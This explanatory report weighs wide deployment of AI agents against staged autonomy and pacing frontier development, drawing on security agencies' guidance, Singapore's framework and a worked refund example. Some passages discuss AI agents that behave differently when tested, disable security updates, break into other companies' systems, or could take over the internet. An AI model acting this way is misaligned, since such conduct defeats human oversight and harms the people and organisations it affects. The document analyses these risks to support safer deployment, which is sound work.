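Evidence from other kinds of work is thinner. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in realistic tests with professionals, AI benefits people in many occupations, but usually only modestly, and mostly by helping rather than replacing them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The study behind those figures estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to making the hours that involved AI about 25% more productive. These figures are old and mostly reflect the use of chatbots rather than agents.

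In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". His assessment contradicts claims that the gains are already large and visible, but it is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, which predicts slow gains. Electricity, for example, had barely affected productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by plugging in motors, and much more once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers.

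The comparison explains why gains might be missing from the statistics, but it can't show that they will arrive, because a technology that never produced any would look the same at this stage. The comparison also suggests that a few months of caution about the riskiest uses would do little harm if reorganising workplaces takes decades, although companies can't start reorganising around agents they don't have.

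National statistics can also miss gains. Bun is free, so fewer crashes for its users would hardly show up in GDP. The evidence supports large gains in some programming work and modest ones elsewhere. That is enough to justify a lot of deployment, though it gives little reason to rush.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment harms people whenever agents do more good than harm. In the invented example of the growing fleet, delaying the expansion by a month would lose about $20 million if supervisors still caught 90% of errors, but would save about $7 million if they caught only 60%. Whether it is better to wait therefore depends heavily on how well people supervise the agents.

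The people who lose from delay are hard to identify. A programmer whose work crashed because of a memory error in Bun had no reason to blame the lack of a rewrite. Sumner says the realistic alternative to the rewrite was to keep fixing such bugs one by one forever. Officials and managers hear from people harmed by an agent but rarely from people an agent would have helped, which probably biases them towards caution.

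Restrictions can also block uses that nobody has thought of yet. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of encryption in a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, because it feared the software would help criminals hide. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption.

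Nuclear power, an example in their original essay, fits their argument less well. Accidents at nuclear plants did their damage locally, but the public backlash is widely thought to have held the technology back in many countries. A serious accident with agents could hold them back in the same way, so anyone concerned about the harms of delay has a reason to avoid deployments that might cause one.

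### Learning from use

Developers can't anticipate everything people will do with a product. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in long chats, apparently because its developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Longer testing might have caught that, but an agent on the open web meets far more situations than a test team can invent. On this view, the quickest way to find its weaknesses is to let people use it.

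The .NET trial is a good example of what a team can learn from using an agent. The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% with proper instructions for setting up the project, though better models may explain part of the rise, since the trial lasted ten months. The team could hardly have learned what its own project needed without trying the agent on it. Organisations also keep much of their knowledge in people's heads, so each may have to learn this for itself, and starting later delays that learning. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the smaller amount users give them. Supporters of deployment can see that gap as missed experience.

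Finding flaws through deployment puts people at risk, however. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but when hospitals used it on patients, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually happens only after the doctor suspects an infection.

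Learning through use works best when errors are frequent, minor and easy to notice, as with rejected code changes. The disasters in the invented example are rare and cause serious harm. Developers of self-driving cars did learn from driving on real roads, but Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could expand at each step.

### Whether companies will restrain themselves

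Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect companies to require that a system perform minor tasks reliably before trusting it with major ones, as they would with a new employee or machine.

They base this partly on a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every condition in which they might be used. Regulators often enforce the same caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. They think AI therefore spreads slowly wherever mistakes are serious, even when the technology improves quickly.

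Critics reply that competition can reward haste. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it often has, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies there could leave workers and customers to bear the harm from accidents, and the haste ended when regulation made the companies pay for that harm. In the self-driving car industry, however, Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

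Four companies (Tesla is the fourth) are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator stepped in. Crashes are also easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with the harms people attribute to social media, where they think market pressure has failed. Researchers still can't firmly tie those harms to particular products.

Agents are likely to make both errors that annoy the buyer and errors that hurt someone else, and companies' self-interest should control the first kind much better than the second. A traveller who gets the wrong flight will notice and complain. If an agent forwards an email containing a stranger's medical details, the stranger may never find out, and isn't the company's customer anyway. Buyers also have little safety information for comparing products, since few developers publish safety results for their agents.

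Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to harms to outsiders is ordinary regulation, including inspections, safety standards and liability, with different rules for different industries. This is a sound reply, but it makes wide deployment conditional on rules that fit agents. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it uses a new device, whereas a browser agent with someone's email password and card number reaches the public as a general-purpose product. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. That may still hold for surgery, but it fits less well with agents that can act on any website their users can.

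### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose tighter restrictions on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that this approach, which they call nonproliferation, would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. Enforcement would have to become harsher over time just to have the same effect. The restrictions would also leave fewer suppliers, which would increase the danger of correlated failure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

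They would rather put the effort into resilience. The measures they list include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. Most of these would be useful even if change came faster than they forecast.

The 2026 sequel replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor separate two claims that readers had confused. The economic effects will be slow because organisations take time to adapt. The risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since attackers can do damage without first adapting an organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people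 who didn't cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that such measures need a stronger justification, especially if resilience would work instead.

These criteria are a stronger argument against banning the release of models than against limiting how deployers use agents. If a bank's agent empties the wrong account, the bank is responsible, so a rule that its staff must approve large transfers puts the burden on the right party. The essays give little support for opposing limits on autonomy in general.

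The paper also expects schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and concedes that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. It calls the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". That record is the weakest point in the case for deploying now, because companies are releasing agents without waiting for governments to build the protections that are supposed to make wide use safe.

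### Agents for defenders

Supporters' most urgent argument is about computer security, because attackers won't wait for defenders to adopt AI. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, warns in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. Defenders who rely on manual work will have less and less time to respond.

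The agency suggests uses for AI at every stage of defence, from planning to recovery after an attack. In one scenario, a company's testers use a model to examine the whole network. The model finds that a harmless-looking setting, an excessive permission and a minor software fault can together give an intruder control of important systems. People checking the three weaknesses separately would probably have ranked each as low priority. In another scenario, AI sorts large numbers of security alerts so that analysts see the serious ones first. The agency describes these uses as possibilities and doesn't measure how much they help.

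Narayanan and Kapoor cite programs that search for software flaws automatically as a precedent. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders can examine their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can. Bun's team now uses one that feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun around the clock and passes any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. According to Sumner, the program had run those parts 100 billion times by July 2026, and this had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

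Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone repairs it, and repairs can go wrong. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and America's National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. Attackers have an advantage that the precedent leaves out, because they lose little if an attack breaks something, while a bank that installs a bad fix may cut off its own customers.

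The Australian Signals Directorate wants AI to be widely used but with little autonomy. It advises organisations to require human approval for any high-impact action, and to let AI act alone only when the action is "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Blocking a suspicious connection for ten minutes might qualify, but restoring a database from last week's backup would need human approval, even during an attack.

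## The case for adding autonomy in steps

Having a person approve every action an agent takes uses up much of the time the agent could save, but without any approval an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Supporters of staged autonomy want deployers to require approval for almost every action at first, and to give an agent more freedom only after it has performed well with less.

Supporters of adding autonomy in steps agree with advocates of wide deployment that people learn a great deal about agents by using them, but point out that the same mistake can do more harm when an agent has more autonomy. If an agent misreads a shop's refund policy while drafting replies, an employee spends a minute correcting the draft, but if it is paying the refunds itself, the shop loses money until someone spots the pattern. It is better to find the fault at the drafting stage, since either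 mistake would reveal it.

### What six security agencies recommend

In May 2026, six government cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

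The agencies divide the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario or example:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs. A company lets a purchasing agent into its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs show only a trusted agent at work.
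- **Design and configuration:** the system has an insecure set-up, for example because nothing separates one agent's environment from another's, so an attacker who breaks into one can reach the rest.
- **Behaviour:** the agent does something nobody intended. Told to keep a server running as much as possible, it might turn off security updates because they require restarts.
- **Structure:** agents, tools and outside services depend on one another, so a small fault in one can spread.
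- **Accountability:** a decision passes through so many agents that nobody can work out which one caused an error, or who should answer for it.

A deployer can reduce privilege and configuration risks before launch by removing permissions and fixing settings. Unintended behaviour and spreading faults are harder to find in advance, which is the main reason to widen access gradually. The agencies recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating continuously to decide when to expand them or roll them back.

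Proponents of adding autonomy in steps want human approval wherever an error could do serious harm, such as before an agent resets a system or deletes important records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that has misunderstood its task is unlikely to judge correctly whether it needs help. Deleting logs should also require human approval, since investigators may need them later.

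Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A shop following this advice might hold each refund overnight so that it can cancel a wrong one, even though customers would prefer their money at once.

The guidance is stricter than a phased approach suggests, because it limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. For now, the phases apply only within those tasks. A strict reading might rule out an agent that only reads customers' order histories. Many companies had already exceeded these limits when the guidance came out. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found that 69% of the systems in use retrieved confidential data.

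### Earned autonomy in Singapore

A companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) proposes relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The Consensus followed a conference in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report recommends that developers use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, and that deployers set the conditions for expanding or restricting an agent's autonomy. It also cites a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which a system automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security problem.

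A deployer gathers evidence about one model, with particular tools and permissions, doing a particular kind of task, so it is slightly misleading to say that an agent has "earned" trust as an employee might. If the model, tools, permissions or task change, some of the evidence no longer applies. Casper and Mindermann note that even without an update, an agent that stores information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. They call the companion report's findings exploratory. The agreement among the report's contributors shows that many experts consider staged autonomy sensible, but not that it prevents harm.

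The most detailed practical guide is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, described the January version as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. A revision in May drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's legal briefing, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

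IMDA's framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It separates how severe a failure would be from how likely it is. Reversibility affects severity, since an agent can easily reschedule a meeting but can't take back an email to another company. Autonomy affects likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. IMDA suggests starting with trained users, trusted tools or low-risk internal systems. It leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and therefore how good an agent's record must be before it gets more autonomy.

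One case study is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

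Dayos considers password resets fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. But undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. The user who requests a reset also confirms the agent's proposed solution, so an impostor could do both. Cancelling the new password two weeks later would not recover files the impostor had copied.

Dayos assigned these limits by type of task, before the agent had a track record. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, came closer to expanding its agents' use in stages. In October 2025, it gave two coding agents to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, it set up central monitoring and ran simulated attacks to test its defences. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers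 in other government agencies and then to contractors, and allows approved outside tools. GovTech describes the problems it fixed between phases but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the agents had to perform before it moved to the second phase.

### A refund agent in three stages

For example, a hypothetical online shop spends about £2 of staff time on each refund request. It will let an agent pay refunds without approval if wrong payments would cost less than 20p per refund on average.

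At first, the agent reads the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, then drafts a decision for an employee to accept or change. It has no access to the payment system. For a sample of requests, employees decide before they see the draft, because someone who sees it first may just agree with it.

Suppose the shop is considering letting the agent pay refunds of up to £20. A wrong payment would cost at most £20, so the shop can tolerate one error in 100 payments. If the agent's error rate were one in 100, the chance of it getting 300 drafts right in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 drafts without an error is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. In general, the number of error-free cases needed is about three divided by the error rate the deployer wants to rule out.

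The shop must choose the sample in advance. If it instead waited for 300 correct drafts in a row, an agent that got one draft in 100 wrong would reach that mark after about 1,900 drafts on average.

With a limit of £200, the shop can tolerate only one wrong payment in 1,000, so it needs 3,000 clean cases. A limit of £2,000 would require 30,000, more than a small shop might see in years, so an employee would keep approving the largest refunds. This follows a principle some researchers propose for agents generally, that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy.

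| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to reach it | What would reverse the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Read orders and the policy, and propose decisions | Good results on past requests, including fraudulent ones | Frequent corrections by staff, or a draft that reveals another customer's data |
| Refunds up to £20 | Pay up to £1,000 a day in total | 300 correct drafts for refunds of this size, and resistance to simulated attacks | Spot checks that suggest more than one error in 100, a sudden surge in claims, or a new model |
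| Refunds up to £200 | Pay up to £5,000 a day in total | 3,000 correct drafts for refunds between £20 and £200, and new simulated attacks | Spot checks that suggest more than one error in 1,000, an attempt to exceed the limit, or a new model |

The daily totals cap the losses if a fraudster finds a message that fools the agent and keeps sending it. The payment system should enforce both limits itself. IMDA prefers such built-in controls to written instructions, which an agent may not follow.

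At every stage, the agent passes proposed refusals to an employee. A wrongful refusal harms the customer but saves the shop money, so a shop that looked only at its own losses would count it as a success. The shop also has to wait before counting a payment as correct, because it discovers some fraud only weeks later.

Autonomy here depends on the type of action. In the second stage, the same agent pays a £15 refund without asking (L5) but needs an employee's approval for a £150 refund (about L4).

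Reversals need to be quick, and the six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does this on a small scale. A programmer can give lasting approval to a type of command, such as one that fetches documentation. If a later command follows the same pattern but also writes an unexpected file, the software can ask for approval again.

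### How much freedom companies gave their agents

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence that companies limit their agents in practice. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Among the 60 systems whose builders answered a question about steps, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran considerably longer.

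The interviews help explain these numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had set out the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment with strict automatic checks. Teams often released agents internally first, where mistakes mattered less and experts were on hand. Another agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system.

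These developers had good commercial reasons to want more autonomy, so their restraint is strong evidence that limited agents can be worth having. It is weaker evidence that the limits made the agents succeed, because the study included no similar projects with looser limits for comparison. The study also recorded each system at only one time, so it can't show whether companies loosened the limits as evidence built up. The limits may well have loosened since 2025. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and events at the University of California, Berkeley, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates.

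The study also shows a practical weakness in staged autonomy. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, a set of tasks with known correct answers, for testing their agent. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. These methods can find many faults, but they give a much less reliable error rate than the refund shop's sample. Without a reliable error rate, a company may give an agent more autonomy simply because nobody has complained.

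### Whether small tasks predict large ones

An agent's good record on small tasks may be weak evidence of how it will handle large ones. Pan and colleagues found in their interviews that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when agents had to combine different kinds of data. A £150 refund may involve several items, a partial return and a discount code, and it is also a more attractive target for fraud. Success with £15 refunds would therefore be the wrong evidence for letting the shop's agent handle £200 refunds.

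The refund shop avoids this by having the agent pay smaller refunds and draft larger ones, so the 3,000 cases that justify the last stage are all refunds of the right size. This method works when a draft is nearly the same as the action. It works less well for a long job, such as moving a company's records to a new system, where each step depends on what the previous steps changed. The agent can practise on a copy of the system, but the copy may lack the unusual records and outside connections that cause trouble in the real one.

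A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which is a harder problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this and add that weaknesses in current testing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If a model can tell drafts from real payments, thousands of good drafts may not predict how it will handle payments. The shop can check real payments at random after each move and keep its spending limits. These precautions would reveal many failures and reduce the losses from them, which is enough for refunds. They are much less reassuring for a permission that could cause a disaster the first time the agent misuses it.

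### Failures too rare to find in a trial

Adding autonomy in steps is practical for refunds, but the same arithmetic shows that rare disasters are very hard to rule out. In the earlier example of a fleet of 10,000 agents, a disaster costing $50 million happened about once in 50 million actions. To rule out that rate with the same confidence as in the refund trial, the owners would need about 150 million actions without a disaster. That is 150 days of work by the whole fleet, which amounts to full deployment. If disasters did happen at that rate, the trial would cause three on average, costing $150 million in total.

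Supporters of staged autonomy can answer that a good track record should never be the only protection against such failures. If an agent has no permission to delete a company's records, nobody needs to estimate how often it would delete them. This is why the agencies' preference for reversibility and containment over efficiency is useful in practice. The refund shop needs only a few thousand cases because its limits keep every possible payment error fairly small.

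This answer works when a deployer can identify the dangerous action and block it without making the agent useless. An email agent has to send emails, and any email could contain something confidential. A delay before sending helps if someone notices the mistake in time, but a deployer can't cap the harm from a leaked medical history the way a £20 limit caps a financial loss. The case for stages is weakest for permissions like this, and continuing to require a person's approval may be the only sensible choice.

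Sharing results can help with moderately rare failures. The agencies encourage organisations to share their evaluation results, and 100 shops using the same agent could collect 30,000 cases far faster than one. But the calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that errors occur independently. A fault that appears only on 29 February would leave every shop with a perfect record until that day, then affect them all at once.

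### New models and the way back

Evidence about an agent can also go out of date before a deployer has collected enough of it. If the shop gets 30 refund requests a day between £20 and £200, it needs 100 days to collect 3,000. If the supplier replaced its model every three months, the shop would have to start again each time before it had finished. The shop could keep using the old version. Pan and colleagues found teams running older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

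A faster option is to save past requests with the correct decisions and run the new model on them. This takes hours rather than months and shows whether the model still gets the old cases right, though it may miss new kinds of error. A shorter live trial can follow. IMDA recommends a full review after material changes, such as a model update or an increase in autonomy, and a lighter one after minor changes to instructions.

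Moving an agent back a stage requires people who can take over its work. IMDA warns that employees can lose basic skills as agents take over routine tasks, until nobody knows how to do the work by hand. If the refund shop dismisses its refund team after a successful year, it can't return to drafts only, even if the agent starts to perform badly. To keep that option, it has to retain enough trained people to approve every refund for a while, which reduces the savings that made the agent attractive. Returning to drafts also helps only if those people examine them properly.

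### Competitors that skip stages

For tasks like this, a rival shop that let its agent pay £200 refunds from the first day would gain only a small advantage. Checking 3,000 refunds at £2 each costs the shop that waits £6,000, and it gets useful drafts in the meantime. The delay matters more to small companies, since a retailer with 3,000 such refunds a day could collect its sample in a day. Competition is likely to put more pressure on companies that sell agents, because customers who choose a rival's product early may never switch.

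The restraint that Pan and colleagues found gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will hold back without a rule forcing them to. But just over half of the systems in the survey mainly served the company's own employees, so many of their mistakes would harm the company itself. Neither the agencies' guidance nor Singapore's framework can restrain a company whose agent's mistakes harm outsiders. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that regulation has not yet caught up with how organisations grant autonomy.

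Staged autonomy is therefore most convincing as advice to a company that itself suffers the harm from its agents' mistakes. When outsiders suffer it, binding rules or liability are probably needed to make companies follow the stages. Liability depends on victims being able to show what an agent did, which they can't do if the deployer kept no logs.

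## The case for withholding high autonomy or slowing down

Adding autonomy in steps doesn't settle how much autonomy agents should eventually have. Some researchers argue that nobody should build or sell agents with the highest autonomy, however good their record. Others want AI development as a whole to slow down until safeguards catch up. Many people hold both views, but they lead to different rules. Developers could keep training more capable models under a ban on full autonomy, while a slowdown in training wouldn't stop companies from giving today's agents more freedom.

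### Autonomy that nobody should build

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue for withholding high autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They work at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months after the paper came out. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, while Mitchell and colleagues define five by how much of a program the language model controls.

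| Level | What the model controls | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a list of fares |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program follows | Sends a customer to bookings or to refunds |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Searches for flights on dates it has worked out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Searches, compares and books |
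| Fully autonomous agent | What the program is able to do, because the model writes and runs new code | Writes its own program to get fares from an airline it has no tool for |

At the first four levels of autonomy, the developer supplies every function the agent can use and can leave out dangerous ones, but a fully autonomous agent can write those functions itself.

To compare the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They identified 14 values that agents might help or harm, and considered how increasing autonomy affects each. They found that the risk grows for nine of them: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for the other five: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability.

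Greater autonomy adds risk in different ways for accuracy, security and safety. An inaccurate model at the tool-call level picks the wrong tool, while a multi-step agent also bases its later steps on the mistake. A developer can stop a lower-level agent from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may create a way to reach them that nobody foresaw. Steps that are harmless separately can do damage in combination, and an agent that clicks and types like a person may not set off any alarm. Trust makes all these risks worse, because people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

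Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human checks with a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the error only by comparing different warning systems.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" reports "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and favors semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control. Its argument that risk grows with autonomy is convincing, because each level removes a point at which someone could have stopped a mistake. But the argument is based on reasoning about published descriptions, not measured harm, and can't show how fast the risk grows. The claim of no clear benefit is weaker, because the paper itself acknowledges that an accurate agent can save more time at higher levels of autonomy. The agents that rewrote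 Bun in 11 days also did it by writing and running code, which the paper classifies as full autonomy.

### What counts as "fully autonomous"

The Bun example also shows how hard the term is to define. Coding agents routinely create and run new code, so the last row of the table would cover them even with a programmer watching. A browser agent that buys things without asking, as Comet does, would count only as a multi-step agent if it wrote no code. Feng and colleagues' L5 doesn't match the last row either, because the user can still switch an L5 agent off.

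Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the agent must be able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to one folder would then be acceptable, while the same agent with a company's passwords might not be. This definition is better, but it makes whether an agent is acceptable depend on its surroundings as well as its design.

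Their recommendations suggest a more practical test. They want reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods to verify that it can't bypass the limits people set. An evaluator can check whether a stop button works while an agent is running its own code, and whether the agent can change its own permissions. A regulator could require both override and verification without deciding which agents are "fully" autonomous. Some products would have trouble meeting even the override requirement, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents in their Index.

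Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who want full autonomy because they expect it to be part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Supporters of AGI hope it will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it. They object to giving up control, but leave open how capable a system may become.

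### More reliability before release

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, said at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. An agent can work alone for hours or days. Bengio concluded that agents need to be far more reliable before release, or users won't be able to trust them with passwords and other credentials.

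The formula for expected harm gives a rough idea of how much more reliable an agent must be to work without supervision. If supervisors catch 90% of its errors, it would have to make a tenth as many without them to keep the expected harm the same. If they catch 99%, it would have to make a hundredth as many, so removing supervision is harder to justify for tasks that people supervise well.

Bengio also warned against waiting for a single moment when AI becomes dangerous. Current models are strong in some areas and weak in others, so he wants evaluators to assess them skill by skill. Evaluators might find an agent reliable enough to file documents alone but not to delete them. This approach fits with staged autonomy, but it requires the developer to produce the evidence before release. Bengio's condition is effectively a ban where no feasible trial could show the necessary reliability, as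 with very rare disasters.

### Calls to slow AI development

The second view concerns frontier models, the most capable at any given time. On 28 July 2026, employees of companies that build these models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August, it had 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

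The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many of them can see how unreleased models behave, so the letter is good evidence of concern among the people best placed to judge, though it does little to show that they agree on when to act. OpenAI's own statement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

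Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the time had come to pace AI development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months, such a group might take over the whole internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

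Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of agents. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law with five elements:

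- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability if safety and security had not improved to match.

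Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's longer plan, which would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

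### Limits on training and limits on release

Amodei also announced several measures that Anthropic was taking on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Some coverage conflated the two decisions, which have different effects.

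| Measure | What it restricts | Direct effect on agents' reach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, at least six weeks | When it starts building its next model | None |
| Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait | How soon a new model helps to develop its successor | None |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Who can use its new frontier models | Keeps customers' agents from running on them |
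| Amodei's proposed government power to block models | Training, internal use and release at any frontier company | Only when the government blocks a release |
| Mitchell and colleagues' ban on full autonomy | What an agent can do outside human control | Removes some permissions, whatever the model |

A delay in training affects agents' reach only later, by postponing the model that future agents would use. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't change the availability of Anthropic's current models. A pause on new releases doesn't change it either. During a delay or a pause, a travel company could still deploy ten times as many booking agents and let them pay without asking for approval.

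Even the effect on future models may be small. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main reason the effect is so small is presumably that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Waiting 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

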